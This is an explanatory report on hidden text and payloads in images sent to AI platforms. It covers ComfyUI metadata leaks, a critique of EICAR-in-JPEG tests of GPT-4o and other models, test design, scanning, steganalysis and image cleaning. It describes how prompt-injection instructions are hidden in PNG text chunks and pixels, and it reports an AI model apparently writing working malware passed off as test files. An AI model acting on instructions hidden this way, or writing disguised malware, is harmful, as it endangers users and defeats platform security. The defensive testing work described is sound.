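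For *API Keys Leaking in PNG Metadata of AI Images*, Marshall collected 2.49 million images from ten communities on the chat service Discord and found ComfyUI metadata in 159,752 of them, about 6%. Of these, 681 contained a working API key, a password that a program uses to access an online service. The keys came from add-on nodes by outside developers, who have no protected field for passwords and so use an ordinary text box. Switching off such a node before generating the picture does not keep the key out of the metadata, because the record of the canvas still includes the node's text.

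These pictures also show how hard it is to judge metadata by its content. Marshall found 5,782 images that contained complete system prompts, which are standing instructions to a language model. One included the claim that the model had "no censorship or guardrails". The people who made these pictures used language models to write image descriptions, and ComfyUI saved the instructions with everything else on the canvas. A detector that looked for text addressed to a model would flag these files, although nobody had put the text there as an attack. The images also kept their text chunks after being shared on Discord, so a platform cannot assume that an earlier service has removed them.

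A workflow controls what ComfyUI does, so a malicious one can cause harm. CISA's *ComfyUI stored XSS and path traversal vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, covers four flaws that the developers fixed in version 0.28.0. In one, nodes that load images accepted a file name from the workflow without checking that the file was in the permitted folder. An attacker who could reach the server, even without logging in, could use a crafted workflow to find out which files existed on the machine and retrieve images from it.

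Two of the other flaws concerned SVG files, which are images that describe shapes in text and can contain scripts. ComfyUI's server delivered uploaded SVG files in a form that let a browser run their scripts when someone opened the files. In one case the script could read access tokens stored in the victim's browser. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not list SVG among the image formats their models accept.

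The image-loading flaw that CISA describes involves workflows sent directly to a server, but a picture could also deliver a harmful workflow. Snyk's *Hacking ComfyUI Through Custom Nodes* explains that an attacker can exploit a faulty add-on node with a workflow that triggers it, even if the workflow never finishes. If the attacker put that workflow in a PNG, the victim would need to have the faulty node installed already, load the picture and run the workflow.

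## Testing AI platforms with the EICAR string

A defender can test whether an AI platform inspects hidden text by uploading an image that contains some and watching the response. The response is hard to interpret because an outsider sees only the model's replies and the files the platform offers for download. In January 2025, Noever and McKee published a test of this kind using the EICAR string. The meaning of their result depends on a narrow rule about when a scanner should react to that string.

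### The rule for the test file

The string is named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), which publishes it. *Test Files and Product Evaluation* (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010) reports that members of CARO, an informal group of malware researchers, wrote it in the early 1990s. They wanted something a helpdesk operator could read over the telephone to a customer whose antivirus software might not be working, so the string contains only capital letters, digits and punctuation, and anyone can type it into a text editor. Saved as a file, it is also a working program for DOS, the operating system PCs used before Windows, and it displays a short message containing its name.

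EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* sets three conditions for the test file:

1. The file begins with the 68 characters of the string.
2. The whole file is no more than 128 characters long.
3. Anything after the string is whitespace, meaning spaces, tabs, line breaks or Ctrl-Z, an old end-of-file character.

A file has to meet all three. The table applies them to some examples.

| File | Begins with the string | 128 characters or fewer | Only whitespace after it | Test file? |
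|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The string and a line break | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The string and a sentence of text | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| A JPEG with the string after the picture | No | No | Yes | No |

The JPEG fails the first condition because it begins with the bytes FF D8, not the EICAR string. It fails the second because it is longer than 128 bytes. An ordinary JPEG needs at least one 64-byte table to rebuild the picture, and that table and the 68-byte string already total 132 bytes.

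EICAR also offers the test file in a ZIP archive, and in a ZIP archive nested inside another. The archives do not meet the conditions, but a scanner that unpacks them finds a file that does. EICAR expects a good scanner to detect the test file in the single archive and perhaps in the nested one.

Antivirus companies are not required to support the test file, but nearly all do. Noever and McKee report that 63 of 66 products on VirusTotal detected the plain string. For EICAR's own ZIP file, MalwareTips' *Verified clean* (2026) lists detections by 62 of 68 products in July 2026, while another seven returned no result.

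### Why EICAR tightened the rule in 2003

The original definition had only the first condition. In 2002 a worm called Bat/Bwg took advantage of this. It was a batch file, a list of commands that DOS runs line by line, and its first line was the EICAR string. DOS could not run that line, so it displayed a "File not found" error and went on to the next command. Many antivirus products reported the worm as the harmless test file.

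Harley and colleagues write that the worm never spread among ordinary users, but it made antivirus companies reconsider the definition. EICAR first proposed that the file be exactly 68 bytes long. Some companies found this wording too imprecise, and others wanted more discussion. EICAR published the current version, with its 128-character limit and list of permitted whitespace, on 1 May 2003. EICAR's web page still includes the rejected "exactly 68 bytes" wording just above the current rule, which may confuse testers.

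The 2003 definition also settled an older dispute over whether a scanner should react to the string in the middle of a file. In *Giving the EICAR Test File Some Teeth*, Abrams (1999) reported that respected researchers disagreed on this. He knew of one scanner that in some configurations reported the string even when it came after the entire core of Windows NT. Under the new definition, such a file is not the test file, so reporting it as one is a false alarm.

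### What Noever and McKee did

Microsoft's rules for outside security testers encourage "dropping EICAR", which means placing the test file on a system to see whether its monitoring raises an alert. Noever and McKee applied the idea to AI platforms. They describe four protocols, each illustrated with a reply from GPT-4o:

1. They uploaded the one-pixel JPEG, and GPT-4o described it and offered to identify its colour. Of the 55 products on VirusTotal, only Gridinsoft flagged the file, using a machine-learning method.
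2. They told the model to split the file at the first four characters of the string. Four more antivirus products flagged the extracted part with the string.
3. They repeated the exercise with the string reversed or in pieces, to test whether the model's code could restore it. GPT-4o reversed a file, computed its hash and offered it for download.
4. They supplied the whole image as Base64 text, the form in which email carries attachments. GPT-4o provided code to turn the text back into a JPEG.

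Other platforms did less:

| Platform | Response to the image | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | Described a one-pixel picture | Split the file in its sandbox and offered the parts for download |
| Microsoft Copilot | Did not flag the file, but picked out the phrase that names the test file | None reported |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | Described a blank or white pixel | Wrote a working script but could not use it on the uploaded image |
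| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Described a blank or white pixel | Wrote a working script but could not use it on the uploaded image |
| xAI Grok-2 | Displayed an error | None |

Copilot's response is odd because a model that receives only the picture cannot read text that follows the image data in the file. Noever and McKee refer to an "OCR version" of the file, which suggests that Copilot had the file's bytes as text, but they do not explain how Copilot obtained them.

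### Differences between the abstract and the experiment

The abstract refers to image metadata, but the test file had the string after the image data. Noever and McKee mention EXIF fields as another possible hiding place but do not report testing them.

The abstract also describes four protocols carried out across several platforms. The paper's details of all four come from GPT-4o. Gemini and Claude completed part of the second protocol, and Copilot and Grok completed none of the extraction steps.

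Noever and McKee used two Linux commands on the extracted string, one to display its contents and one to compute its hash. Neither command runs a file as a program, so the abstract's claim that files were "potentially executed" in the platforms' workspaces needs the most careful reading. Because the string is a DOS program, a Linux sandbox would also need a DOS emulator to run it. A supplementary table lists 14 tasks that a user could ask for, such as searching for readable text or measuring randomness. Analysts use most of these to study a suspicious file without running it.

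The fourth protocol is the least complete. GPT-4o's quoted reply describes what will happen "after running this code", so it does not establish that the code ran. If it did, the result was the original JPEG with the string still at the end, and someone would then have to extract the string as in the second protocol.

Because a user gave every command, the results leave open whether GPT-4o would have found the text by itself.

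Noever and McKee do not report uploading the plain test file, which was the most important missing control. A platform with an EICAR-compliant scanner should flag that file. If it does not, its failure to flag the JPEG is not evidence about images in particular.

### What silence on the JPEG means

Noever and McKee write that 63 of 66 products flag "any file containing the traditional string". Their own JPEG contains the string, but only one product flagged the file. This is because a scanner that follows the EICAR rule looks for a file that begins with the string and contains almost nothing else.

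*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), addresses this kind of misreading. AMTSO considers the test file an installation check, not a measure of how well a scanner detects malware. It says a product that ignores a modified version "is not behaving incorrectly", and gives the string inside a document as an example of what a scanner should not report as the test file. By this standard, the 54 products that did not flag the JPEG followed the specification, and the result is not evidence that they would miss malware in the same position.

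AMTSO accepts "some sort of wrapper", such as an archive, provided that the test file inside is unchanged. A ZIP archive lists the files it contains and where each one starts, so a scanner can extract the test file exactly. A JPEG, which is arguably also a wrapper, has no such list for bytes after its end marker. A scanner could still treat those bytes as a separate file, find a valid test file and reasonably report it. This would be useful, but the EICAR rule does not require it.

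Other testers had made the same mistake. Harley and colleagues describe an anonymous writer who, in a series of messages to security mailing lists in 2003, reported changing three letters of the message that the test file displays. All nine scanners had recognised the original inside a ZIP archive, but six ignored the altered version, and the writer concluded that their detection was crude. At a conference in Paris in 2010, another group split the string, encrypted it and placed it inside other data, then presented the resulting misses as weaknesses. Harley and colleagues reply that these were the expected results. They all worked in the antivirus and testing industry, which gave them a reason to defend the products, but the published rule supports them here.

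Even a correct detection shows little about a scanner's other signatures. Abrams points out that a compliant scanner with four-year-old signatures would still find the string, and that at least one product kept its EICAR signature in a separate file. A detection by that product would not show that its other signatures were even installed. Grooten (2018), in *Throwback Thursday*, reports that staff at VB100, a certification programme for antivirus products, scan the EICAR test file soon after installing a product to check that it works before the real tests begin.

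### Picture files that scanners do flag

Five years before Noever and McKee, the security researcher Didier Stevens helped a friend who needed harmless picture files that antivirus products would detect. Stevens (2020), in *mimikatz Is My New EICAR*, first added the EICAR string to one-pixel images, and noted that most products ignore it there "according to specs". Stevens then replaced the string with mimikatz, a well-known program that attackers use to steal Windows passwords. VirusTotal gave these counts:

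| Image | Added content | Products that flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | EICAR string after the picture | 6 of 55 (11%) |
| PNG | EICAR string after the picture | 7 of 58 (12%) |
| JPEG | EICAR string as a comment | 2 of 57 (4%) |
| JPEG | Mimikatz program | 19 of 58 (33%) |
| PNG | Mimikatz program | 15 of 57 (26%) |
| JPEG | Mimikatz as a program library | 12 of 57 (21%) |

The mimikatz rows show that some scanners search beyond the picture for programs they recognise. Noever and McKee would have underestimated how many scanners inspect trailing data if they had tested only the EICAR string. Most products on VirusTotal still missed mimikatz, a famous hacking tool, inside an image. This supports the concern about images better than the EICAR results do, because antivirus companies have good reason to detect mimikatz anywhere.

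Stevens repeats the caution that VirusTotal understates what the products detect on customers' computers. The tests are also old, and each count comes from a single file. The post gives no count for mimikatz outside an image, so a reader cannot calculate how many fewer products detected it inside one.

Detection counts for the same kind of file vary widely. In May 2025 an anonymous reader of the blog reported 23 detections out of 62 for an image with the EICAR string, four months after Noever and McKee published a count of 1 out of 55. The reader did not describe the image or say where the string was. Position alone can greatly change the count. In another experiment, Stevens added the same Windows driver to a ZIP file in two different places and got 13 detections out of 60 for one and 4 out of 61 for the other.

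### The best case for the experiment

The criticism applies mainly to the first protocol, because the second ended with the string in a file of its own. That file should meet the EICAR rule, so a compliant scanner should flag it. In the Paris tests of 2010, scanners that monitored files in use generally detected the string once a program had restored it, even if it had been encrypted. If such a scanner had been active in OpenAI's sandbox, it should have blocked or removed the extracted file. Instead, GPT-4o displayed the file, computed its hash and offered it for download.

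This is reasonable evidence that nothing in the sandbox stopped the file in January 2025, but only if the file met the rule. Noever and McKee's count casts doubt on that, because a valid test file should have drawn about 63 detections and they report only four more than for the JPEG. They note that a space at the end changed the file's hash from the standard one, but the rule permits a space, so the space would not explain the low count.

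One possible explanation is that the extracted file lacked its first four characters. Noever and McKee split the file at the start of the EICAR string, and Python's usual command for splitting text discards the characters at which it splits. The remaining text would not begin with the string, so most scanners would correctly ignore it. This is a guess, since Noever and McKee do not print the code. The hash cannot settle the question because it does not show how much the file changed.

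Two simpler observations by Noever and McKee are better supported. The platform did not remove trailing data from the image before it reached OpenAI's sandbox, and none of the replies they quote included a warning that the file contained more than a picture. Their recommendation that platforms inspect metadata and data after the end of an image follows from these observations and does not depend on how antivirus products treat the EICAR string.

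Noever and McKee also argue that the model's help is a risk in itself, because it guided the user through each stage. They call this "uplift", a term for the extra ability that an AI system gives to an attacker. The test could not show whether GPT-4o would also help with something harmful. Splitting a file and computing a hash are ordinary tasks, and the EICAR string is harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse. They acknowledge that most such actions are pranks that users play on themselves, but add that a user can download the result and pass it on, much like an infected email attachment. The risk is greater when one person makes the image and another uploads it, but Noever and McKee did not test that case.

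The results date from early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on the platforms of 2026. The closest recent work, *Agentic AI Defense*, tests images with hidden instructions on a system its authors built. Some of the 2025 findings are certainly out of date. Claude and Gemini could not run their scripts on the uploaded image then, but Anthropic and Google now let developers supply files to their code tools.

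### Designing a better test

A new test should separate questions that the 2025 experiment combined. A platform may scan uploads and ignore files that its own sandbox creates, or it may remove trailing data without scanning anything. The model may also notice hidden text that the platform's scanner passes. Each of these needs its own comparison, so the tester should prepare a set of samples that differ in one respect at a time:

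| Sample | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A clean image | Whether the platform accepts and processes an ordinary file |
| The plain EICAR file | Whether anything on the platform reacts to the string |
| EICAR's official ZIP file | Whether the scanner unpacks archives |
| The same image with 68 neutral characters after the picture | Whether the platform rejects or removes trailing data in general |
| The same image with 68 neutral characters in a comment | Whether the platform rejects or removes metadata |
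| The same image with the EICAR string in each position | Whether the content of the hidden text changes the result |
| An image with harmless content that the scanner is known to flag | Whether the scanner inspects the whole image |

If the platform refuses both an image with neutral text appended and one with the EICAR string appended, it probably rejects any trailing data. If it refuses only the one with the EICAR string, a scanner has probably recognised the string. If it accepts the plain EICAR file without any reaction, the tester cannot tell from the image tests whether it detects malware.

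Some platforms accept only certain file types. In *GuardDuty is no longer tagging EICAR Test File as "THREATS_FOUND"*, a thread on Amazon's support forum, a developer describes this problem with GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service, which can scan files that customers store in Amazon's cloud. The developer reports that a PDF containing the EICAR string triggered an alert for months and then stopped doing so. Other users recommended the plain text file, but the developer's upload form accepted only PDF, JPEG and PNG, and renaming the text file as a PDF did not work. The developer then considered putting the string in a JPEG, but the EICAR rule does not require scanners to flag that file.

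#### Finding a harmless sample that scanners flag

The last sample in the table is the hardest to obtain. Mimikatz triggers more scanners than the EICAR string, but it is a working hacking tool, and a tester should not place it on somebody else's platform. *April 1st 2020* (Stevens, 2020) describes a safer picture, an image in the old FlashPix format with added code in Microsoft Office's macro language. No image viewer can run this code, because FlashPix does not support it. The earlier post had promised a picture with more detections than any of the mimikatz images. However, a platform that accepts only common formats such as JPEG and PNG would refuse the FlashPix file, so it is more useful for testing a scanner directly.

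Someone who operates the scanner can run a better test with a random string of their own. They write a signature that matches the string in any type of file and at any position, as ClamAV allows, and then hide the string in test images. If the scanner flags the string in a text file but misses it in an image comment or after the image data, the tester has found a gap without handling anything harmful.

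Outsiders cannot add signatures to a platform's scanner, but a company could publish a test image for its own platform. CloudCar, a type of test file that AMTSO describes, is a precedent. Each antivirus company provides its own version, which only its online service detects, so a tester can check that a product can reach that service. AMTSO doubts that many companies would adopt a single new test file for other functions, partly because testers would misuse it as they have misused the EICAR file. A file for one platform would not require companies to agree on a shared one.

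Testers should check that home-made samples are harmless before using them. *Testing with live malware* (2026), by the antivirus company G DATA, describes a free detector for Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals login credentials. The detector came with test files labelled as simulations in their comments, but some of them deleted users' folders and sent data to criminals. G DATA suspects that the developer asked an AI model for files that behaved like the worm, and that the model wrote working malware. The developer has since made the files harmless. Most samples for testing an AI platform can use neutral text instead of imitating malware.

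#### Recording each stage

Testers should record upload, extraction and download separately, because a control may work at one stage and not at another.

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Upload | Whether the platform accepted, refused or changed the file, with the exact message and the hash of the copy in the sandbox |
| Extraction | Whether the model agreed, whether the code ran, and the length, first bytes and hash of the extracted file |
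| Download | Whether the platform offered the file, whether anything blocked it, and whether the downloaded copy matches the one in the sandbox |

The length and first bytes of the file that Noever and McKee extracted would have resolved the uncertainty about it. Testers should then scan the extracted file with the products that flagged the plain EICAR file. This is a fairer comparison than raw VirusTotal counts, because the number of products that return a result varies between scans.

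Antivirus software on the tester's own computer can also distort the results. It may delete a sample before the upload or block it after the download, and the tester could mistake this for a response by the platform. Using an isolated computer without active antivirus monitoring avoids this problem.

Trials should also vary the wording of the request. One set should ask only for a description of the image, and a second should ask whether the file contains anything besides a picture. Both test whether the model or the platform finds hidden text. A third set can give exact instructions for extraction, as Noever and McKee did. This tests whether the platform stops someone who already knows the text is there.

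One trial per request is not enough, because a model can respond differently to the same request. If a model warns the user with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no warning in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 30 trials produce no warning, a tester can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 10%, whereas after one trial without a warning, *p* could still be as high as 95% at the same confidence level. Each trial should start in a new session so that earlier replies do not influence it. The tester should also record the date, model version and upload method, since companies change their models and how they handle uploads.

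File scanning varies less from trial to trial, but an outsider may not see its results. A platform could log an alert and let the file through without the user noticing. The activity that Microsoft encourages is a test of monitoring, so the tester needs to know whether the security staff received an alert. The best test is therefore one in which the tester gives the operator the time and hash of each upload, and the operator checks the logs. Without those details, the alerts may be hard to find. Harley or one of his co-authors used to receive weekly reports of tens of thousands of EICAR detections from an email-scanning company, but could not tell from them who had sent the files.

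## Checking and cleaning images before processing

A platform can examine an image most thoroughly right after upload, when it has every byte of the file and no program has extracted anything yet. It can inspect the file for hidden data, or clean it by building a new file from the visible picture. Inspection leaves the original intact, but it misses some payloads and raises false alarms. Cleaning removes metadata and trailing data whether or not they are harmful, so users lose some information they need.

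### Checking the structure of the file

A strict parser follows the rules of a file format from the first byte to the last and reports whatever does not fit. For a JPEG or PNG, the check has five steps:

1. Compare the opening bytes with those of the formats the platform accepts, and ignore the file name.
2. Step through the segments or chunks by their stated lengths, and refuse the file if a length runs past its end.
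3. List every comment, application segment and text chunk.
4. Find the true end of the picture and count the bytes after it.
5. Save any such bytes as a separate file, identify its type and scan it.

The fourth step would have found the text in Noever and McKee's image, and the fifth would have produced a valid EICAR test file, which a scanner should report.

The check is fast because the parser does not need to rebuild the picture. It also detects new or encrypted payloads, because it flags any bytes after the end of the picture, whatever they contain. Unlike the pattern rules that Koch and colleagues tested, it does not need a new pattern for each combination of formats.

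A strict parser misses any payload stored where the format allows data, such as in a comment or the pixels. It also flags some ordinary photos because they have data after the image. For example, many Android phones can save a "motion photo", a still picture followed by a short video in the same file. A platform could accept these photos if the video passes its own structural check, but the video may also contain hidden data.

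### Reading metadata as text

Image formats allow metadata, so the platform has to inspect its contents. It can extract each text field, decompress it if necessary, and scan it as a separate text file.

When content is extracted from an image into its own file, the scanner classifies it as text and finds it at the start of the file, so it can apply signatures that would not match inside a JPEG. For example, a comment that contains only the EICAR string becomes a valid test file.

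Some metadata fields have a predictable form. A camera's make is a short name, and an exposure time is a number. A rule that flagged programming symbols in the camera fields would probably have caught the PHP command in the JPEG that Cisco Umbrella investigated. Descriptions and comments can hold any text, so a rule like this doesn't work for them. ComfyUI's workflows, for example, legitimately contain code-like text and instructions to language models.

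Checking the metadata fields adds a few small files to scan for each image. It misses new code that matches no signature, and instructions written in everyday language. It can also expose private information, because metadata can include names and GPS positions, and alerts that quote the whole field would copy these into the security team's logs.

### Decoding to a fixed depth

An attacker can encode the text so that it no longer matches a signature. One of the three hiding methods in *Agentic AI Defense* encodes an instruction in Base64 and stores it in a PNG text chunk. The platform can decode the Base64 once and scan the resulting text.

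The platform has to limit the number of decoding rounds. If a program tries each of *k* decoders on every result, a single field requires up to *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*d* attempts after *d* rounds. With five decoders, that is 155 attempts after three rounds and 3,905 after five. The actual number is usually much lower, because most attempts fail when the data is not valid in that encoding. The platform also needs a separate limit on the size of decompressed output. A common compression method used in PNG files can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so one megabyte could expand to a gigabyte.

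Amazon's GuardDuty has similar limits for the stored files it scans. AWS's *Malware Protection for S3 Expands File Size and Archive Scanning Limits* (2025) reports that the maximum rose from 1,000 to 10,000 files per archive. GuardDuty extracts up to 100 levels of nested archives, but AWS warns that files with extreme compression may reach limits even if their extracted contents are below the quota.

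When a scan reaches a limit, the platform should record the file as not fully scanned. If it recorded the file as clean, an attacker could escape detection by adding one more layer of encoding.

Decoders also produce meaningless results from ordinary text. For example, the word "test" is valid Base64. A sensible rule is to ignore very short strings and rescan a result only if it is readable text or a known file type.

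Encrypting the payload defeats this method. *Agentic AI Defense* also describes a way to scatter the payload's bits across the pixels in an order that depends on a password, so a scanner without the password would have to guess the order.

### Statistical tests on the pixels

Steganalysis is the search for traces that hidden data leaves in a picture. One classic test counts how often each colour value occurs. In an ordinary photo, the values 200 and 201 usually occur different numbers of times. If a program replaces the lowest bit of every value with bits of a compressed or encrypted message, many 200s become 201s and many 201s become 200s, so the two counts become nearly equal. If many such pairs have nearly equal counts, the picture probably holds a message.

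A short payload is harder to find. A 100-character instruction needs 800 bits, and about half of those will already match the bits they replace. Hiding it in a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would change only about 400 of the three million colour values.

Newer detectors are neural networks that learn from pairs of clean and altered images. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) compared seven of them and one older statistical detector on 12 hiding methods. When the training and test images came from the same collection, the two best networks averaged an F1 score of about 0.97 on hidden text, while the older detector averaged about 0.58 to 0.60. The networks trained in half an hour or less, and most took about 1.5 milliseconds to check an image, or about 25 minutes of computing for a million images.

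The scores fell sharply when the researchers changed the collection of photos or the hiding method. The table names the detector and hiding method for four examples.

| Detector | Change between training and test | F1 without the change | F1 with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | Other photos, text hidden with CLPSTNet | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| SiaStegNet | Other photos, text hidden with CLPSTNet | 0.98 | 0.03 |
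| StegNet | Other photos, picture hidden with DS | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet | Other hiding method (HiDDeN to CLPSTNet) | 0.98 | 0.03 |

An F1 of 0.03 means the detector found almost none of the altered images. Most networks still recognised two hiding methods in a different collection of photos because those methods left distinctive traces, but a defender cannot count on an attacker using either one.

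The photos used to train a detector matter because cameras and editing programs leave their own patterns in a picture's fine detail, and a detector can mistake an unfamiliar pattern for a hidden message, or a hidden message for one of these patterns. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, using photos that three Flickr users had taken with a Sony, a Nikon and a Canon camera. A detector trained on photos from the same source made errors on 1% to 3% of images. A detector trained on other photos, with only the JPEG compression settings matched, had an error rate 30 to 45 percentage points higher. For the Canon camera, its error rate was 46%, compared with 50% for guessing.

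Abecidan and colleagues reduced the gap by using 500 unlabelled photos from each user to imitate how that user's photos had been processed. Error rates were then 6 to 9 percentage points higher than the matched detector's for the Sony and Nikon cameras, and 24 to 27 points higher for the Canon. Their method assumes that all the photos went through the same processing and that the analyst knows the hiding method. An AI platform receives photos from thousands of cameras and programs, and doesn't know how they were processed or which hiding method was used.

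Attackers can also design hiding methods to evade these detectors. *Style as Cover* (2026) describes one that disguises the changes by giving the picture an artistic style. Two standard detectors classified its images correctly 51% and 51.5% of the time, compared with more than 60% for most of the other methods tested. Chaganti and colleagues concluded in 2021 that steganalysis was not ready for everyday use in companies, and for uploads from unknown sources that still seems right.

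### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that works as well on uploads as in the laboratory can produce mostly false alarms, because hidden payloads are rare. Suppose a platform receives one million images and 10 of them carry a payload. A detector that catches 99% of the payloads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean images would flag about 10 payloads and 1,000 clean images.

| | Images | Flagged |
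|---|---|---|
| With a payload | 10 | 9.9 |
| Clean | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,010 |

Only 9.9 of the 1,010 alarms, or about 1%, are real. The 99% is the share of payloads the detector catches, not the probability that a given alarm is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the staff need about 84 hours to find the 10 payloads.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common payloads are. If 10,000 of the million images carried one, perhaps during an attack on the platform, the same detector would raise 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be real.

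Sun and colleagues used test sets in which half of the images carried a payload, so their detectors' scores are much higher than they would be on real uploads. An F1 of 0.97 on such a set could mean that the detector catches 97% of altered images and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones. On the million uploads above, that detector would raise 30,000 false alarms.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 100,000. To be 95% confident that it meets this standard, a tester would need to run it on about 300,000 clean images without a single false alarm. Sun and colleagues took 7,200 images from one of their two photo collections and used a fifth of them, about 1,440, for testing.

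A second check can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two independent detectors with the error rates in the table would both flag, on average, 9.8 of the payloads and only one clean image. But the same unusual photo may confuse both detectors, which would reduce the gain.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the platform does next. Refusing an upload annoys the user, and manual review takes up the security team's time. If the platform instead cleans every flagged image automatically, users lose some metadata, and most of them never notice. In its *Model Armor overview*, Google Cloud recommends that customers of Model Armor, its screening service for AI applications, first run the service in a mode that logs what it would have blocked, measure the false alarms on ordinary traffic, and only then turn on blocking.

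### Rebuilding the picture

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software copies the parts of a file that the user needs into a new file and discards the rest, without checking whether any of it is malicious. This is simple for images, because a decoder already separates the picture from everything else in the file.

Koch and colleagues wrote such a program, called ImSan. It works as follows:

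1. It opens the image with Pillow, which decodes the picture into pixels.
2. It writes the pixels to a new file, with the option to leave out all metadata switched on.
3. The new file has nothing before or after the picture and nothing in the comment areas, because ImSan never copied those parts.

The team ran ImSan on 392 image polyglots, drawn at random from the set they had generated, and examined the code of the resulting files by hand because one of their own detectors might have missed something. ImSan had disarmed all 392, which puts the true failure rate for such files below about 0.8% at 95% confidence.

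The result applies only to the kinds of polyglot in the sample, which had the second format in a comment area or after the picture. The test did not cover data hidden in pixel values, and the team left the study of commercial CDR products and ways to bypass them for future research.

CDR has its own security risk because the platform must decode an untrusted file before cleaning it, and a flaw in the decoder could let a malicious image take control of the program. Koch and colleagues note that researchers reported two vulnerabilities in the image library Pillow in 2022, and they recommend running ImSan in an isolated environment. AI platforms already decode uploaded images to show them to the model, so cleaning mostly adds a second place that needs the same protection.

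Cleaning helps only if later programs receive the cleaned file. A model that receives only pixels gets no metadata or trailing data, so cleaning just the model's copy changes little. Cleaning matters for the copies sent to the sandbox, metadata readers and other users.

According to *Agentic AI Defense*, companies typically apply CDR to attachments but not to logos in email signatures, where the paper's attack hides its payload. The paper also warns that CDR does not reliably remove metadata or data hidden in frequency values. The metadata warning does not apply to ImSan, which leaves out all metadata, although a commercial product with different settings may keep some. The warning about frequency values is more serious because those values are part of the picture itself.

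### What survives cleaning

Data hidden in an image's pixels survives if the cleaner saves the new file as a PNG with the same dimensions, because this keeps the decoded pixels exactly. Saving the image as a JPEG or resizing it changes the pixels, which can destroy the hidden data.

| Where the payload is | New PNG, same size | New JPEG | Resized and saved as JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata or trailing data | Removed | Removed | Removed |
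| Lowest bits of the colour values | Survives | Usually destroyed | Usually destroyed |
| Frequency values | Usually survives | May survive if the changes are strong enough | Less likely to survive |
| Visible text | Survives | Survives if legible | Survives if legible |

Sun and colleagues tried this on three social networks. They used their best method for hiding one picture inside another, uploaded 10 altered images to each network and downloaded them. They recovered the hidden pictures from X and Instagram, which applied no further compression, but none from Facebook, which compressed the images heavily. Ten images per network is a small sample, and the networks may change their settings.

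Facebook's compression is not a dependable defence either. An attacker can upload an image, compare it with the downloaded copy to learn how Facebook processes images, and train a hiding method to withstand that processing. Sun and colleagues found that such training recovers part of the lost quality. They suggest that platforms vary their compression at random so that attackers have no fixed process to copy.

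An attacker who wants hidden data to survive compression faces a trade-off, described in *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (Wang, Byrnes and colleagues, 2021), between how much a method can hide, how hard the data is to notice and how much damage it tolerates. Copyright watermarks need to tolerate damage, so they usually carry little data. Two methods suited to short messages never recovered a complete sentence in the main tests of Sun and colleagues' study. More elaborate methods add redundancy. Pulsar, for example, generates a new picture around a message and includes error-correcting codes so that the recipient can repair moderate damage. For this reason, *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (2025) uses Pulsar as a hard test for a program that cleans images as they enter a network.

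Some cleaning tools deliberately alter an image's pixels. *Favicon Trojans* (2025) describes ImageDetox, a 2020 program that neutralises hidden code without trying to detect it. This approach doesn't require a list of hiding methods, but the platform must decide how much damage to the picture is acceptable. Compression strong enough to destroy a robust hidden message can also blur small print that a user wants the model to read.

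On an AI platform, data that survives in the pixels is less dangerous than it may appear, because a program has to know the hiding method, and often a password, to turn it back into text. A program can recover metadata and trailing data just by printing them. Removing only these two therefore blocks the easiest routes with little effect on the picture. It does not stop visible text, which a model can read directly.

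### The cost of removing metadata

Some metadata affect how a picture looks, so a cleaner needs two extra steps, both easy to add. It has to rotate the pixels before discarding the orientation field, or a photo taken on a phone may appear sideways. It also has to convert the image to a standard colour range before discarding the colour profile, or the colours may shift.

Other metadata are useful in themselves. A file in DICOM, the usual format for medical scans, stores the patient's identity and details of the scan along with the picture, and a doctor may be unable to use the picture without them. Koch and colleagues cite research showing that a DICOM file can also contain a complete Windows program, so hospitals can't assume that these files are safe. DICOM is not among the formats that ImSan can clean.

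Investigators also need the original image for its camera data and its hash. A cleaned copy has a different hash, so they cannot match it to the file an attacker sent. A platform can keep the original for a limited time in restricted storage, away from the model and its tools.

Users may also want the metadata. OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* lists extracting a document's author and creation date among the tasks ChatGPT can do with an uploaded file. A cleaner that removed all metadata would break this feature for documents and its equivalent for photos. As a compromise, the cleaner could copy only a few fields with strict formats, such as the date, GPS position and exposure time. Reading each value as a number and rewriting it in a standard form would leave no room for a sentence or a command. The cleaner would still remove free-text fields, such as the description and comment.

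#### Signed records of origin

The hardest case is a signed record of where an image came from. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA record can state which camera or AI system made an image and describe later edits. It also contains a hash of the image and a signature from the company that made the record, so a reader can check that neither the image nor the record has changed.

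Rebuilding the picture breaks this link. If the cleaner leaves out the record, the new file has no proof of origin. If it copies the record, the hash no longer matches the new file, and a checker will report a change. The platform should therefore verify the record before it cleans the image and store the result separately. It could also sign a new record that refers to the old one and lists the cleaning as an edit. A valid signature shows who made the record and that the image is unchanged since then, but not that the text in the record is safe for a model to read.

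The law is starting to protect these records. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose publicly available generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in the images those systems create. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also prohibits large social networks, file-sharing services, messaging services and search engines from knowingly stripping records of origin that follow a widely adopted standard. The prohibition covers services that distribute content to people who did not create it, so it probably doesn't apply to a private upload to a chatbot. A platform that lets users share images publicly should check whether its cleaner complies.

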